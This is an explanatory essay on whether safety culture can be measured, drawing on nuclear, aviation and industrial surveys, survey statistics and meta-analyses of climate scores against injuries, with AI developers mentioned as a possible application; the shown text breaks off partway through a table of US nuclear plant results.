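# Whether safety culture can be measured in AI developers and other high-reliability organisations

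## What safety culture is and what measuring it would require

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with aims such as output, cost or speed. The term comes from nuclear power. Airlines, oil companies, hospitals and their regulators adopted it later, and some researchers now apply it to AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the frontier of capability.

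Organisations that run dangerous technology often declare that safety comes first. The declaration is easy to make, so it is not enough to tell which of them mean it. For more than thirty years, regulators, investigators and academics have looked for better evidence. They have sent questionnaires to staff, counted reported problems, carried out external inspections, and compared what managers announce with what they reward.

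Suppose a company that launches rockets has a written rule that any engineer may stop a launch. (An AI developer could have the same rule for releasing a model.) An auditor can confirm in five minutes that the rule exists. It takes longer to find out whether the engineers believe in it. And perhaps nobody in the company will know whether it would honour the rule until a junior engineer objects on the morning of an expensive flight that is already late.

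### Where the term came from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel of the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term "safety culture" in INSAG-1, its report on the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion, but did not clearly define it. INSAG-4, *Safety Culture* (1991), defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at a nuclear plant "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

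This wording covers both structure and attitude. Management builds a framework, staff respond to it, and good practices fall short if people apply them mechanically. The wording also treats safety culture as a kind of success, since an organisation has one only if safety issues get the attention they deserve. The psychologist Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, likened this usage to a "safety heaven" that one either has or lacks. Safety culture in this sense is awkward to measure, because an assessor must first judge how much attention each issue deserved. The neutral usage, in which a plant's safety culture can be good or poor, at least lets an assessor place organisations on a scale.

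The IAEA panel recognised that safety culture is intangible, and expected everyone in the industry to reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore looked for tangible signs and listed more than a hundred questions that an assessor might ask, such as whether anyone can name a case in which attitude to safety decided a promotion, and whether managers use a delay in restarting a plant over a safety concern to show that safety comes first. The panel meant these questions for self-examination and warned against treating them as a yes/no checklist. The IAEA then moved some way towards measurement by sending out teams to assess safety culture and, in 1996, proposing key indicators for those teams. The 2016 version of the definition, which the radiation-protection glossary ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, merely widens "nuclear plant safety" to "protection and safety".

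Chernobyl also shows that a verdict about safety culture can stay the same when the facts behind it change. In 1986 the IAEA panel relied heavily on a Soviet account that blamed the operators almost entirely. By the time it published a revised account in 1992, the panel had learned that some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule. It had also learned that the control rods had a design fault, which was observed at another plant in 1983 but never corrected. The panel shifted much of the blame to the design and the regulators, but it kept its verdict of deficient safety culture and extended it to the whole Soviet nuclear industry.

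The panel may well have been right. Soviet regulations contained many of the necessary requirements, but nobody enforced them. When the operators could not reach the planned power for the test, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think. The idea of safety culture is meant to describe failures like these. But the panel reached its diagnosis only after the explosion, and kept it even when the evidence changed greatly. A measure of safety culture would have to be able to detect problems before an accident, and its results would have to change when the evidence did.

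### Three levels, and the difference between culture and climate

Many experts on organisational culture rely on a theory by Edgar Schein, a psychologist at MIT. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter of advice to the US aviation regulator, sets out his three levels:

- Artefacts, the visible part: how people talk to each other, how they handle conflicts, whom managers reward and punish.
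- Declared values: mission statements, core principles, written policies.
- Shared assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they rarely state them.

At the rocket company, the launch rule is a declared value. The log of past stops and the later career of the last engineer who used the rule are artefacts. The assumption might be that a good engineer always finds a way to fly. Nobody wrote that down, and new staff learn it by watching.

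Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, describes culture as what a group has learned in the course of surviving and holding together. Founders impose their values, the group does well, and later members come to assume that those values are the obvious way to behave. An assessor therefore learns little by asking about these assumptions directly. Schein recommends group interviews instead, and describes how a colleague asks workers what the important rules in their job are, whether it is ever all right to break one, and why it is all right in that case. The answer to the third question reveals the assumption. One crew in New York, for example, left off their safety glasses in manholes on a hot day because the glasses steamed up and they could not see their work. At the rocket company, an assessor would ask the engineers when it is all right to let the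 launch go ahead despite a doubt, and why.

Guldenmund turns Schein's model into a research procedure. The researcher collects artefacts and declared values, proposes assumptions that would explain them, predicts a situation in which those assumptions should be visible, and checks whether they are. The researcher then revises the assumptions and repeats the process until new data add nothing and it is clear that a relevant group of people shares them. The work is slow and produces a description rather than a score.

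Safety climate is easier to measure than safety culture. It is how much priority staff think safety really has at a given time, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Griffin and Curcuruto treat it as a set of shared perceptions, which can exist in a team, an organisation, an industry or a country. According to Guldenmund, climate research grew out of social psychology and relied on numbers, whereas the study of culture came from anthropology and used mainly qualitative methods. Of the three levels of culture, Guldenmund places climate with the declared values, equating it with attitudes, while Schein places it among the artefacts, but both put it outside the core.

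If 80 per cent of the rocket company's engineers say today that they could stop a launch, that figure describes the company's safety climate. It might fall to 40 per cent in the week after the company dismisses someone for stopping one. The assumption that led managers to dismiss him is part of the culture, and they already held it when the figure was 80 per cent.

### Organisations with good records

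Another line of research began with organisations that seemed to have the right culture already. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) Charles Perrow had argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Partly in reaction, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues went to see how some organisations manage to avoid them. They studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid. High-reliability organisation is their name for an organisation that runs hazardous technology for long periods with few serious accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises the work for AI researchers, using the five habits that Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld drew from it in 1999:

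- Preoccupation with failure. Staff study every known failure and near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not), and they read a long quiet spell as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify. The organisation keeps people of different training, so that an odd reading gets more than one explanation.
- Sensitivity to operations. A small group always has a detailed grasp of what the system is doing.
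- Commitment to resilience. Teams rehearse surprises and practise improvising.
- Under-specification of structures. Decisions go to whoever has the expertise, and any person can raise an alarm and halt operations.

The launch rule is part of the last habit. An assessor could try to turn the whole list into a measure by visiting an organisation, looking for the five habits and adding up the points.

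The researchers drew up the list of habits by studying organisations they had chosen for their good records. Without a comparison group facing the same hazards, nobody can tell whether organisations that had accidents shared those habits. Serious accidents are also rare, so a good record may be partly luck. If an organisation runs a 5 per cent risk of a serious accident each year, independently of other years, its chance of twenty clean years is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance is about 82 per cent. So out of a hundred organisations at the higher risk, about 36 would look highly reliable after two decades, and a visitor who studied only those 36 would find habits to credit for their records.

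It is also unclear whether the good safety record belongs to a whole organisation or only to parts of it. Some of the model cases were US Navy aircraft carriers, but the Navy also ran the *Vincennes*, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Dietterich cites an account by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that the Navy introduced high-reliability practices on cruisers of that type only after the shootdown. The five habits are reasonable hypotheses about what keeps an organisation safe, but anyone using them as a measure needs separate evidence that they work.

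### Three tests for a measure

That evidence has to show that a measure captures what it is meant to capture (construct validity), gives stable results (reliability), and predicts something that matters (predictive validity).

Rocket engineers might be asked in a survey, "Could you stop a launch?" An engineer may answer yes because she has read the rule, because she likes her supervisor, or because she doubts that the form is anonymous. None of these reasons shows whether the company is willing to give up a launch. The safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration had a similar problem. In 2022 it surveyed its staff with a general-purpose culture inventory, which sorts norms of behaviour into constructive, passive/defensive and aggressive/defensive. The National Academies committee that reviewed the survey judged that inferring safety culture from these categories took a considerable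 leap. For 2023 the office switched to questions based on ten safety culture traits from the IAEA. It wrote them too quickly for extensive statistical testing, and the committee could confirm only their face validity, meaning that they appear to cover the right topics.

A measure is stable if the same people give roughly the same result when asked again a month later, provided nothing has changed, and if two assessors who visit the same site agree. Interpretive methods may not meet the second condition. Guldenmund asks whether a second researcher following Schein's procedure would decipher the same assumptions, and notes that Schein never explicitly addresses the question. A measure can also be too stable. If the company dismisses an engineer for stopping a launch and the climate score does not change, the questionnaire is measuring something other than safety climate.

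The obvious outcome for a measure of safety culture to predict is accidents. Where accidents are too rare to count, an assessor can use an outcome that is easier to observe, such as whether engineers with doubts go on to stop launches. But a measure can predict outcomes without measuring culture. Staff at more dangerous sites may give more negative answers and also have more accidents, simply because the sites are more dangerous. Guldenmund's 2000 review of the field found that very few researchers had reported any evidence of construct or predictive validity, and that most had gone no further than face validity.

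### Something an organisation has, or something it is

Some scholars think the tests already assume too much. Scholars have disputed the definition of safety culture from the start. *Safety Culture* (Bisbey, 2019) describes a debate that extends to whether safety culture is a distinct thing at all, while the number of publications about it keeps rising. Cooper complains of too many definitions in *Navigating The Safety Culture Construct* (2016) and calls for consensus, though he is a consultant with his own model to promote.

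Officials and scholars disagree about what kind of thing culture is. Most officials treat it as a variable, which an organisation can have more or less of and managers can raise. World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* reports that the agency presents its model as a way for organisations to set goals, make changes and measure progress. On the other view, culture is a description of what the organisation is. Guldenmund, who leans this way, thinks one should study a culture without judging it, as an anthropologist would. Safety is inherently a matter of judgement, so he calls the marriage of the two an unhappy one. Schein has a different objection, which is that only groups have cultures and "safety" is not a group. Executives, engineers and operators each have their own assumptions about safety, so he doubts that one can attribute a single set to the whole organisation.

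Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they see culture as a product of history, permeated by power, that affects which actions people regard as available and legitimate. They warn engineers against treating it as an operating system that one can install. Their extreme case is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Before its launch in January 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that cold weather raised the risk of failure. They were free to object, but NASA launched anyway. Kroll and colleagues argue that the organisation must agree beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive, instead of debating it afresh each time.

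This argument seems right about installing a culture, but it is much weaker against measuring one. People measure many things they cannot install, such as rainfall. An outsider could also check the criterion that Kroll and colleagues propose by finding out whether the company committed itself in advance, how often engineers objected, how often the launch stopped, who overruled the objections, and where those engineers work now. The IAEA panel was counting on signs of this kind in 1991, and even Guldenmund, who takes the core of a culture to be hidden, starts by collecting what is visible.

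Schein's objection is harder to answer. It is a reason to report separate results for executives, engineers and operators rather than a single score for the whole organisation. Visible signs can also be ambiguous. A log with no stopped launches is equally consistent with a company where nothing has gone wrong and one where nobody dares to speak. To tell the two apart, someone has to find out how many doubts the engineers kept to themselves, which only the engineers know.

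## How staff surveys turn answers into a score

In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar published the first questionnaire for measuring safety climate. He gave it to workers in 20 Israeli factories that made metal goods, food, chemicals and textiles. He based the questions on signs from the literature that an organisation takes safety seriously, such as the involvement of top managers, the status of the safety officer and frequent inspections. He then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer alike, and dropped the questions that fitted no group, which left 40 questions in eight groups.

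Zohar defined safety climate in terms of perceptions "that employees share about their work environment", as quoted by Judge, Mosher and Simpson in *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*. Researchers using this definition must check that employees agree, because an average describes a factory only if the people in it see roughly the same thing. Zohar found that they did. He also found that factories with higher averages tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. This was encouraging, although it rests on 20 factories and on the inspectors' opinions.

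Later researchers have mostly used the same method. They choose what to ask about, write questions, get staff to answer them, check that the answers are consistent with each other, average them, and compare the average with something.

### Choosing the dimensions

A dimension is one aspect of safety climate, which researchers score separately using several questions. A Nordic team, Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues (2011), in *Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)*, settled on seven dimensions and 50 questions. Three of the dimensions concern managers and four concern the workgroup:

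- managers' safety priority, commitment and competence
- how far managers give workers a say in safety
- how justly managers treat people after accidents and near misses
- workers' own commitment to safety
- workers' safety priority and refusal to accept risks
- communication, learning and trust in colleagues' competence
- workers' trust that safety systems work

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted ten IAEA traits, including a questioning attitude, decision-making and an environment for raising concerns. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency built a 75-item questionnaire on these traits and tried it in one large branch. Hahn and Murphy (2008) tested a much shorter scale, with six questions, in healthcare and nuclear energy.

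After more than forty years, there is still no standard list of dimensions. Da Silva, Bornia and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of industrial questionnaires in *Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings* (2026) and found that the questionnaires had 3 to 11 dimensions and 7 to 81 questions. They argue that the disagreement is mostly about labels, because they could sort all the dimensions into four domains: safety management, organisational resources, worker involvement and working conditions.

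This agreement is weaker than it sounds. The reviewers created the four domains themselves by grouping dimensions with similar meanings, and the domains are very broad. Most of the studies also used NOSACQ-50, Zohar's scale or adaptations of them, so some themes recur because researchers borrowed from each other. Even versions of the same questionnaire can differ in how many dimensions they have. A Persian version of NOSACQ-50 ended up with six and a Thai version with five.

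The reviewers rated the validation work "inadequate" in 20 of the 27 studies. Their standard is harsh, because the weakest part decides the rating and an unreported step counts as missing. This especially lowers the ratings of older studies. NOSACQ-50 got the top rating. Some of the variety may come from method alone. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* points to differences in how researchers generate questions, whom they sample and how they name the groups that emerge. *Safety Climate in High Safety Maturity Organisations* also criticises the lack of a common set of dimensions, and offers a further scale for organisations whose safety management is already advanced.

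The choice of dimensions affects the score. The FAA's bluntest question about competing aims is whether there is pressure to finish tasks quickly "at the cost of safety". It is in an optional module outside the 75 core items, so an organisation that hurries its staff could leave it out and still report on all ten traits.

### Writing the questions

Kines and colleagues began with 67 questions, 41 of them about the workgroup. They printed those 41 on cards and asked six people who knew nothing about safety research to match each card to the dimension it seemed to belong to. On average, the six people chose the dimension the researchers had intended for only 52 per cent of the cards. The team reworded, moved or deleted the worst questions.

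The questionnaire's items also use "We who work here" instead of "I". Respondents report what they observe in the group, so their answers depend less on personal temperament. At the rocket company, "We who work here can stop a launch over a safety concern" is closer to what a climate survey is meant to measure than "I can stop a launch over a safety concern", which is about one engineer's position and nerve.

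The FAA team gathered more than 700 questions from 13 existing surveys and kept about 300 that matched an IAEA trait. Specialists then rated how well each question measured its trait, which cut the number to 146. Staff representatives rated whether their colleagues could understand and answer each one, which cut it to 75. Among the survivors are:

- "Individuals feel free to stop work when uncertain."
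- "Leaders place safety before production." (This one comes from NOSACQ-50.)
- "Individuals can report safety issues without fear of negative consequences."

The answer options need testing too. NOSACQ-50 originally had five, with "Neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. On some questions, people who chose the middle option did not hold middling views, judging by their other answers. Kines and colleagues gave half of 139 construction workers all five options and the other half the same options without the middle one. This kind of mismatch between the chosen option and the other answers appeared in 22 questions with five options and three with four, so they removed the middle option. The FAA used five options plus "NA/Don't know", but its report recommends six with no midpoint for future use.

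Some people agree with everything in a survey, so researchers can identify them by reversing some of the questions, so that agreement signals a poor climate. An engineer who agrees both that anyone can stop a launch and that launches here go ahead despite doubts has probably stopped reading the questions. Kines and colleagues compared answers to direct and reversed questions and found 93 such respondents among 753 construction workers, about one in eight, whom they excluded from the main analysis. The FAA's 75 culture questions are all worded so that agreement signals a good culture, which means that someone who agrees with everything gives the agency a good score.

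### Who answers, and how frankly

The FAA branch invited 7,734 employees and got 2,879 usable replies, a response rate of 37.2 per cent. Suppose that 80 per cent of those who replied felt free to stop work. The true share among all those invited could be anywhere from about 30 per cent, if none of the rest felt free to, to about 93 per cent, if all of them did. With a response rate of 70 per cent, the IAEA's target, the range would narrow to between 56 and 86 per cent. The extremes are unlikely, but it is hard to guess whether the score is too high or too low. Frightened staff may not reply, which would raise it, or staff with a grievance may be the most eager to reply, which would lower it.

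Researchers often check whether the people who replied resemble the workforce. Worthington and colleagues compared each office's share of the replies with its share of staff and found the pattern they expected. But one office accounts for 5.8 per cent of the replies and only 1.0 per cent of the workforce, which means roughly 160 people said they worked in an office of roughly 80. Some presumably ticked the wrong box, but the researchers had promised confidentiality and did not check answers against employment records. Even if the shares matched perfectly, the people in each office who did not reply might think differently from those who did.

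A high response rate can also be misleading. In *The development and validation of the Chinese safety climate scale*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report a rate of 95.62 per cent among workers at Shanghai Disney Resort, but this is the share of the 1,642 returned questionnaires that they kept. They do not report how many workers received the link and did not respond.

Those workers got the survey link from their department managers, and more than half of the questions were about their direct supervisors. The survey was anonymous, and the managers had been through a tutorial on privacy and consent, but a worker who doubted the anonymity might still have given high scores to be safe. The average was 4.39 out of 5 for supervisors and 4.32 for top management. These may be honest scores from a well-run resort, but the survey gives no way to distinguish them from scores given out of caution.

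The FAA went further to protect respondents. An outside contractor held the answers, and the agency received results only for groups of at least eight. But the report describes the survey link as unique to each employee in one passage and as anonymous in another. A unique link lets the organisers remind only those who have not replied, but the data could be used to identify people. Answers sent through an anonymous link can't be traced, though one person can reply many times.

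Staff who are afraid may also avoid giving a clear answer. On some of the FAA's topics, including how the organisation finds and resolves problems, more than 10 per cent chose "NA/Don't know" or up to a fifth, and sometimes more, gave neutral answers. Worthington and colleagues suggest that the questions did not apply to these people or that they were reluctant to answer truthfully. The report's scoring rule leaves "Don't know" out of the average, which makes the score too high if the reluctant staff are the ones with bad news.

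Even without fear, people tend to give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Kines and colleagues tried to limit it by asking people what they perceive rather than what attitudes they hold, because earlier work suggested that attitude questions are more prone to it. This seems sensible, but people may also agree with a statement such as "our managers put safety first" because they like to speak well of their workplace.

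### Checking that the questions belong together

If several questions measure one dimension, a person who answers one of them positively should tend to answer the others positively too. Cronbach's alpha measures this. For k questions,

α = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − Σs_i² / s_T²)

where s_i² is the variance of the answers to one question (roughly, their average squared distance from the mean), Σ means adding these up over all the questions, and s_T² is the variance of people's total scores. When the questions have nothing to do with each other, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. When people who score high on one question score high on the rest, the totals spread out more, and alpha rises towards 1.

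By convention, an alpha of 0.70 is good enough. The seven NOSACQ-50 scales had alphas between 0.71 and 0.87 in their first trial, and the two Chinese scales had 0.91 and 0.94. But alpha also rises when a researcher adds questions, even if the questions are no more closely related than before. If every pair of questions correlates at 0.3, alpha is about 0.63 with four questions, 0.79 with nine and 0.90 with twenty. The two lowest alphas in the first NOSACQ-50 trial, 0.71 and 0.73, belonged to management scales with only four questions each. Kines and colleagues added two questions to one and three to the other, and in the next trial, among Swedish food workers, the alphas were 0.81 and 0.88.

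Alpha is calculated from answers given in a single sitting, so it cannot show whether scores are stable over time, and it does not distinguish a sincere "agree" from a cautious one. Researchers still use it more than any other check. Every study in the review by da Silva and colleagues reported a figure for internal consistency, but few tested whether the questionnaire works the same way in different groups.

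To keep its survey under ten minutes, the FAA gave each person only two randomly chosen questions per trait. Because nobody answered the full set, the FAA could not carry out the usual statistical checks. Worthington and colleagues strongly recommend giving everyone all the questions next time.

Another check is whether the scores correlate with other measures. Kines and colleagues found that workers who rated the climate higher also reported more safety motivation and fewer rule violations. But the same workers supplied both sets of answers, so workers keen to make a good impression would produce the same pattern. The pattern also appeared in averages for whole building sites, which makes individual temperament a less likely explanation. However, a site where everyone is cautious about what they write down would still look good on both measures.

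### Checking that the team agrees

Suppose two teams of ten rocket engineers rate the statement "I can stop a launch over a safety concern" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Both teams average 4.0.

To see whether an average describes a team, researchers use an agreement index:

r_wg = 1 − s² / σ²

Here s² is the variance of the team's answers, and σ² is the variance expected if everyone answered at random. On a five-point question with all answers equally likely, σ² is 2. The index is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the answers vary as much as random ones.

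| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | one 3, eight 4s, one 5 | five 3s, five 5s |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Variance (s²) | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| r_wg | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Share answering 4 or 5 | 90% | 50% |

In Team A, nearly everyone thinks they can probably stop a launch. In Team B, half are certain they can and half won't commit either way, so the average matches nobody's answer. The five who are certain might be senior engineers and the others new recruits, in which case whether a doubtful launch stops would depend on who noticed the problem. A common rule of thumb is that researchers should use a team's average only if its r_wg, a measure of agreement within the group, is at least 0.70. Team A meets that threshold and Team B does not.

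Some surveys instead report the percentage of answers that are positive. One is the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture (HSOPS), issued by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. This method would make the difference between the two teams obvious, because they would score 90 and 50 per cent.

The index depends heavily on how random answering is defined. If people avoid criticising their employer, even careless answers will fall mostly between 3 and 5. If those answers are spread evenly over the three options, their variance is only 0.67, and Team A's index drops from 0.89 to 0.67, just below the usual threshold. This social desirability bias can therefore produce apparent agreement as well as a high average.

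### From teams to the organisation

Agreement within teams is only half of what a researcher needs, since every team in the industry might agree on the same polite answer. The intraclass correlation, ICC(1), shows how much of the variation in answers goes with the group that people belong to:

ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

MSW is the average variance within groups, k is the number of people in each group, and MSB is k times the variance of the group averages. Teams A and B have the same average, so MSB is 0 and ICC(1) is −0.11, which researchers read as no difference between the groups. ICC(1) does not reflect the split in Team B. If Team B had instead given eight 2s, one 1 and one 3, ICC(1) would be 0.90, because you could almost predict an engineer's answer from their team.

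Real values are much lower. Across 34 Nordic building sites, ICC(1) for the seven NOSACQ-50 scales ranged from 0.08 to 0.19. Differences between sites therefore accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation, and the rest was noise or differences between people on the same site. Kines and colleagues consider this satisfactory, and point out that safety motivation, a property of individuals, reached only 0.04.

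Averaging workers' answers makes the score more reliable. A second statistic, ICC(2), estimates how reliable a group's average is, and it ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 with about 16 workers per site. With four workers per site, the same data would give roughly 0.26 to 0.48, so averages for small teams are mostly noise. Anonymity rules also suppress these averages. At the FAA's response rate, a team of ten would return about four questionnaires, so neither Team A nor Team B would appear in the results if the minimum were eight responses. The organisers would have to merge them into a larger unit, although Zohar and Luria (2005) treat the climate of a subunit and the climate of the whole organisation as separate things to measure.

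A score of 4.0 means little without an earlier score, another organisation's score or a target to compare it with. Each comparison assumes that the questionnaire works the same way in both cases. A 3 means "neither agree nor disagree" on a five-option scale but "agree" on NOSACQ-50's four-option scale. Worthington and colleagues warn against even small changes in wording. However, the Flight Safety Foundation describes an aviation survey of up to 11 dimensions that usually needs tailoring to each organisation. Tailoring may make the questions suit staff better, but it also makes scores harder to compare.

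Translation causes similar trouble. NOSACQ-50 exists in more than 45 languages, according to *NOSACQ-50 translations*, a page by NFA, the Danish research centre that maintains the questionnaire. NFA asks for each new version to be tested on the people who will use it. In the first Nordic trial, some questions worked slightly differently from one country to another. Kines and colleagues dropped nine of these from the management scales but kept others in the workgroup scales to have enough questions. They advise users to bear this in mind when comparing countries.

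Comparing an organisation with its own past avoids most of these problems if the questions stay the same. But the FAA branch was reorganising and changing leaders when its staff took the survey. If the score rises next time, the safety climate may have improved, or staff may just be relieved that the reorganisation is over.

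## Whether survey scores predict accidents

Companies often use safety climate surveys as an early warning of accidents. Workplaces with higher scores tend to have fewer injuries, but the link is modest, and some of it probably exists because injuries lower the scores. In 2004, *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* reported that researchers had struggled for 25 years to find evidence linking the scores to safety performance. Better evidence appeared over the next decade.

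### What the pooled studies found

A single study usually covers too few workplaces to establish whether survey scores predict accidents, so researchers combine many studies in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives larger studies more weight. The results here are correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means higher climate scores tend to go with fewer injuries, and a correlation of 0 means scores and injuries have no straight-line relationship.

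Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis compared survey scores with involvement in accidents. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reports her average correlation as −0.22 in studies that looked back at accidents before the survey and −0.35 in studies that recorded accidents after it. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) gives the second figure as −0.33. Its own meta-analysis counted injuries, from slips and trips to those that kept people off work. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) counted both accidents and injuries.

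| Meta-analysis | Whose climate score | What came first | Results pooled | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | individuals and groups mixed | accidents | 25 | −0.22 |
| Clarke | individuals and groups mixed | survey | 6 | −0.33 or −0.35 |
| Christian and colleagues | groups | not separated | 6 | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | individuals | injuries | 32 | −0.16 |
| Beus and colleagues | groups | injuries | 10 | −0.29 |
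| Beus and colleagues | groups | survey | 11 | −0.24 |

These averages include a correction for the unreliability of questionnaires, so they estimate what a perfectly reliable questionnaire would show. Without the correction, the −0.24 in the last row is −0.22, which is the figure that applies to real questionnaires.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common. For −0.24 it is about 6 per cent, so other things account for the remaining 94 per cent of the differences in injuries between groups. Another way to picture it is to take 100 sites and divide them into halves twice, once by climate score and once by injury rate. If both measures follow a bell curve, a site in the lower half for climate has this chance of being in the worse half for injuries:

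P = 1/2 + arcsin(|r|) / π

If the correlation between climate scores and injuries is −0.24, a site in the lower half for climate scores has a 58 per cent chance of being in the worse half for injuries. With a correlation of −0.39 the chance is 63 per cent, and with no correlation it would be 50 per cent. Among 100 sites, a correlation of −0.24 means that about 29 of the 50 with the lower climate scores would be in the worse half for injuries and 21 would not. This could help someone who runs all 100 sites decide where to send inspectors, but it is weak evidence of whether any one site is safe.

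The correlation also varies widely around these averages. Beus and colleagues estimate that in 95 per cent of settings the true correlation between a group's climate and its later injuries lies between −0.65 and 0.18. The survey may therefore predict injuries well in some workplaces, while in others it may be useless, or better scores may even go with slightly more injuries.

Survey scores correlate much more strongly with safe behaviour than with injuries. Morrow and colleagues report correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 from the three meta-analyses for behaviour that employees reported themselves, such as following procedures. But the same people supply both sets of answers, so social desirability bias could account for much of the correlation. Injury records avoid this problem, but they are incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace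 injuries and illnesses go unreported.

### Whether low scores come before the injuries

If a technician at the rocket company loses a finger, her colleagues may conclude that managers care less about safety than they had thought, and rate them lower in next month's survey. A researcher who then compares the survey with the past year's injury records will find that low scores go with injuries, even though the scores did not predict those injuries.

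Many studies compare survey scores with earlier accidents, because those records already exist. Of the 53 results that Beus and colleagues pooled, 42 came from such studies. Earlier researchers had mostly treated these studies as an inferior way of testing whether safety climate affects injuries. Beus and colleagues argued that they instead test whether injuries affect safety climate, and averaged their results separately.

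For groups, climate correlated at −0.29 with past injuries and at −0.24 with later injuries. The difference is very small, as the researchers acknowledge, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Clarke's averages differ in the opposite direction, though she mixed individual and group scores. So it is unclear which effect is stronger, but a low score collected after an accident is poor evidence that the climate was bad beforehand.

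Surveying staff first does not fully solve the problem either. A dangerous site may have had many injuries last year, which lowered its score, and will have many next year because it is still dangerous. If injury rates in successive years correlate at 0.8 (an assumption), last year's injuries alone would produce a correlation of −0.29 × 0.8 = −0.23 between today's score and next year's injuries, close to the observed −0.24 even if climate had no effect. To find out whether a survey adds anything, a researcher would have to test whether it improves a forecast based on past injuries. The averages of Beus and colleagues are simple correlations, which do not test this.

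Some questionnaires include questions about how risky the job is. Beus and colleagues do not count these as part of safety climate, because work on an oil rig is risky however seriously the managers take safety. Half of the questionnaires containing irrelevant material had at least one question of this kind. In studies that looked back at past injuries, irrelevant questions strengthened the correlation between scores and injuries, so a questionnaire could look more valid because it measured something other than climate. Studies that surveyed groups before counting injuries had very few of these questions, which makes their results more credible.

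Questions about managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries most consistently. Across ten results, scores on these questions correlated at −0.30 with later injuries, and this was the only dimension for which the estimated range of true correlations excluded zero. Managers' commitment is also one of the dimensions researchers most widely agree on.

The few studies that followed workplaces over time had mixed results, according to Morrow and colleagues. Zohar found in 2000 that the safety climate of work groups in one manufacturing company predicted minor injuries over the next five months. Neal and Griffin followed groups for five years and found that climate influenced motivation, which influenced safe behaviour, which in turn predicted the following year's accidents. Climate did not predict those accidents directly. In a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, the correlations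 were in the expected direction but too weak to rule out chance with so few installations.

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) compared survey answers from 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a chemical company with the company's incident records for the year before and the year after the survey. The study covered process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and releases from a plant, rather than individual injuries such as falls. The 12 questions included some from an earlier survey of BP refineries, done after the 2005 explosion at Texas City.

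The question about good housekeeping gave the best results. Its correlation with moderately serious environmental incidents was −0.28 for the year before the survey and −0.42 for the year after. Yet across all 12 questions, four levels of severity and both years, only 7 of the 96 correlations with environmental incidents were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about five. Four of the seven concern housekeeping, so that link may be real, but the study does not show that climate in general predicts such incidents.

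Another question, similar to the rocket company's launch rule, asked whether operators could take corrective action when safety devices failed, including shutting down. The average score across sites was 4.2 out of 5, one of the higher scores in the survey, and its correlations with environmental incidents ranged from −0.06 to 0.06. Staff at sites with many incidents were about as confident that they could take such action as staff at sites with few.

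### Surveys and plant performance in US nuclear power

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, once noted that evidence of culture affecting operational safety was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. Morrow and colleagues set out to provide such evidence for nuclear plants. Two of them worked for the regulator and one for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's safety body, which owned the survey data. The data covered 63 sites, or 97 per cent of the country's operating nuclear plants, so volunteering by plants with better safety cultures could have biased the sample only slightly.

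The institute drew about 100 names at random from each site's staff and long-term contractors. Of the 6,333 people it invited between June and August 2010, 48 per cent replied, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. The researchers cut the survey from 110 questions to 60, in nine groups, and averaged each site's answers on a scale from 1 to 7. They compared these averages with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

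The table below shows the correlation between the overall survey score and each performance measure, with statistically significant correlations in bold. Higher values on every measure mean worse performance.

| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams (immediate reactor shutdowns) | **−0.37** | **−0.27** |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | **−0.36** |
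| Inspection findings linked to wider weaknesses | **−0.39** | −0.20 |
| Those findings that concern human performance | **−0.28** | −0.12 |
| Those findings that concern finding and fixing problems | **−0.37** | **−0.27** |
| Unresolved patterns in the findings | −0.23 | **−0.26** |
| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | **−0.30** |
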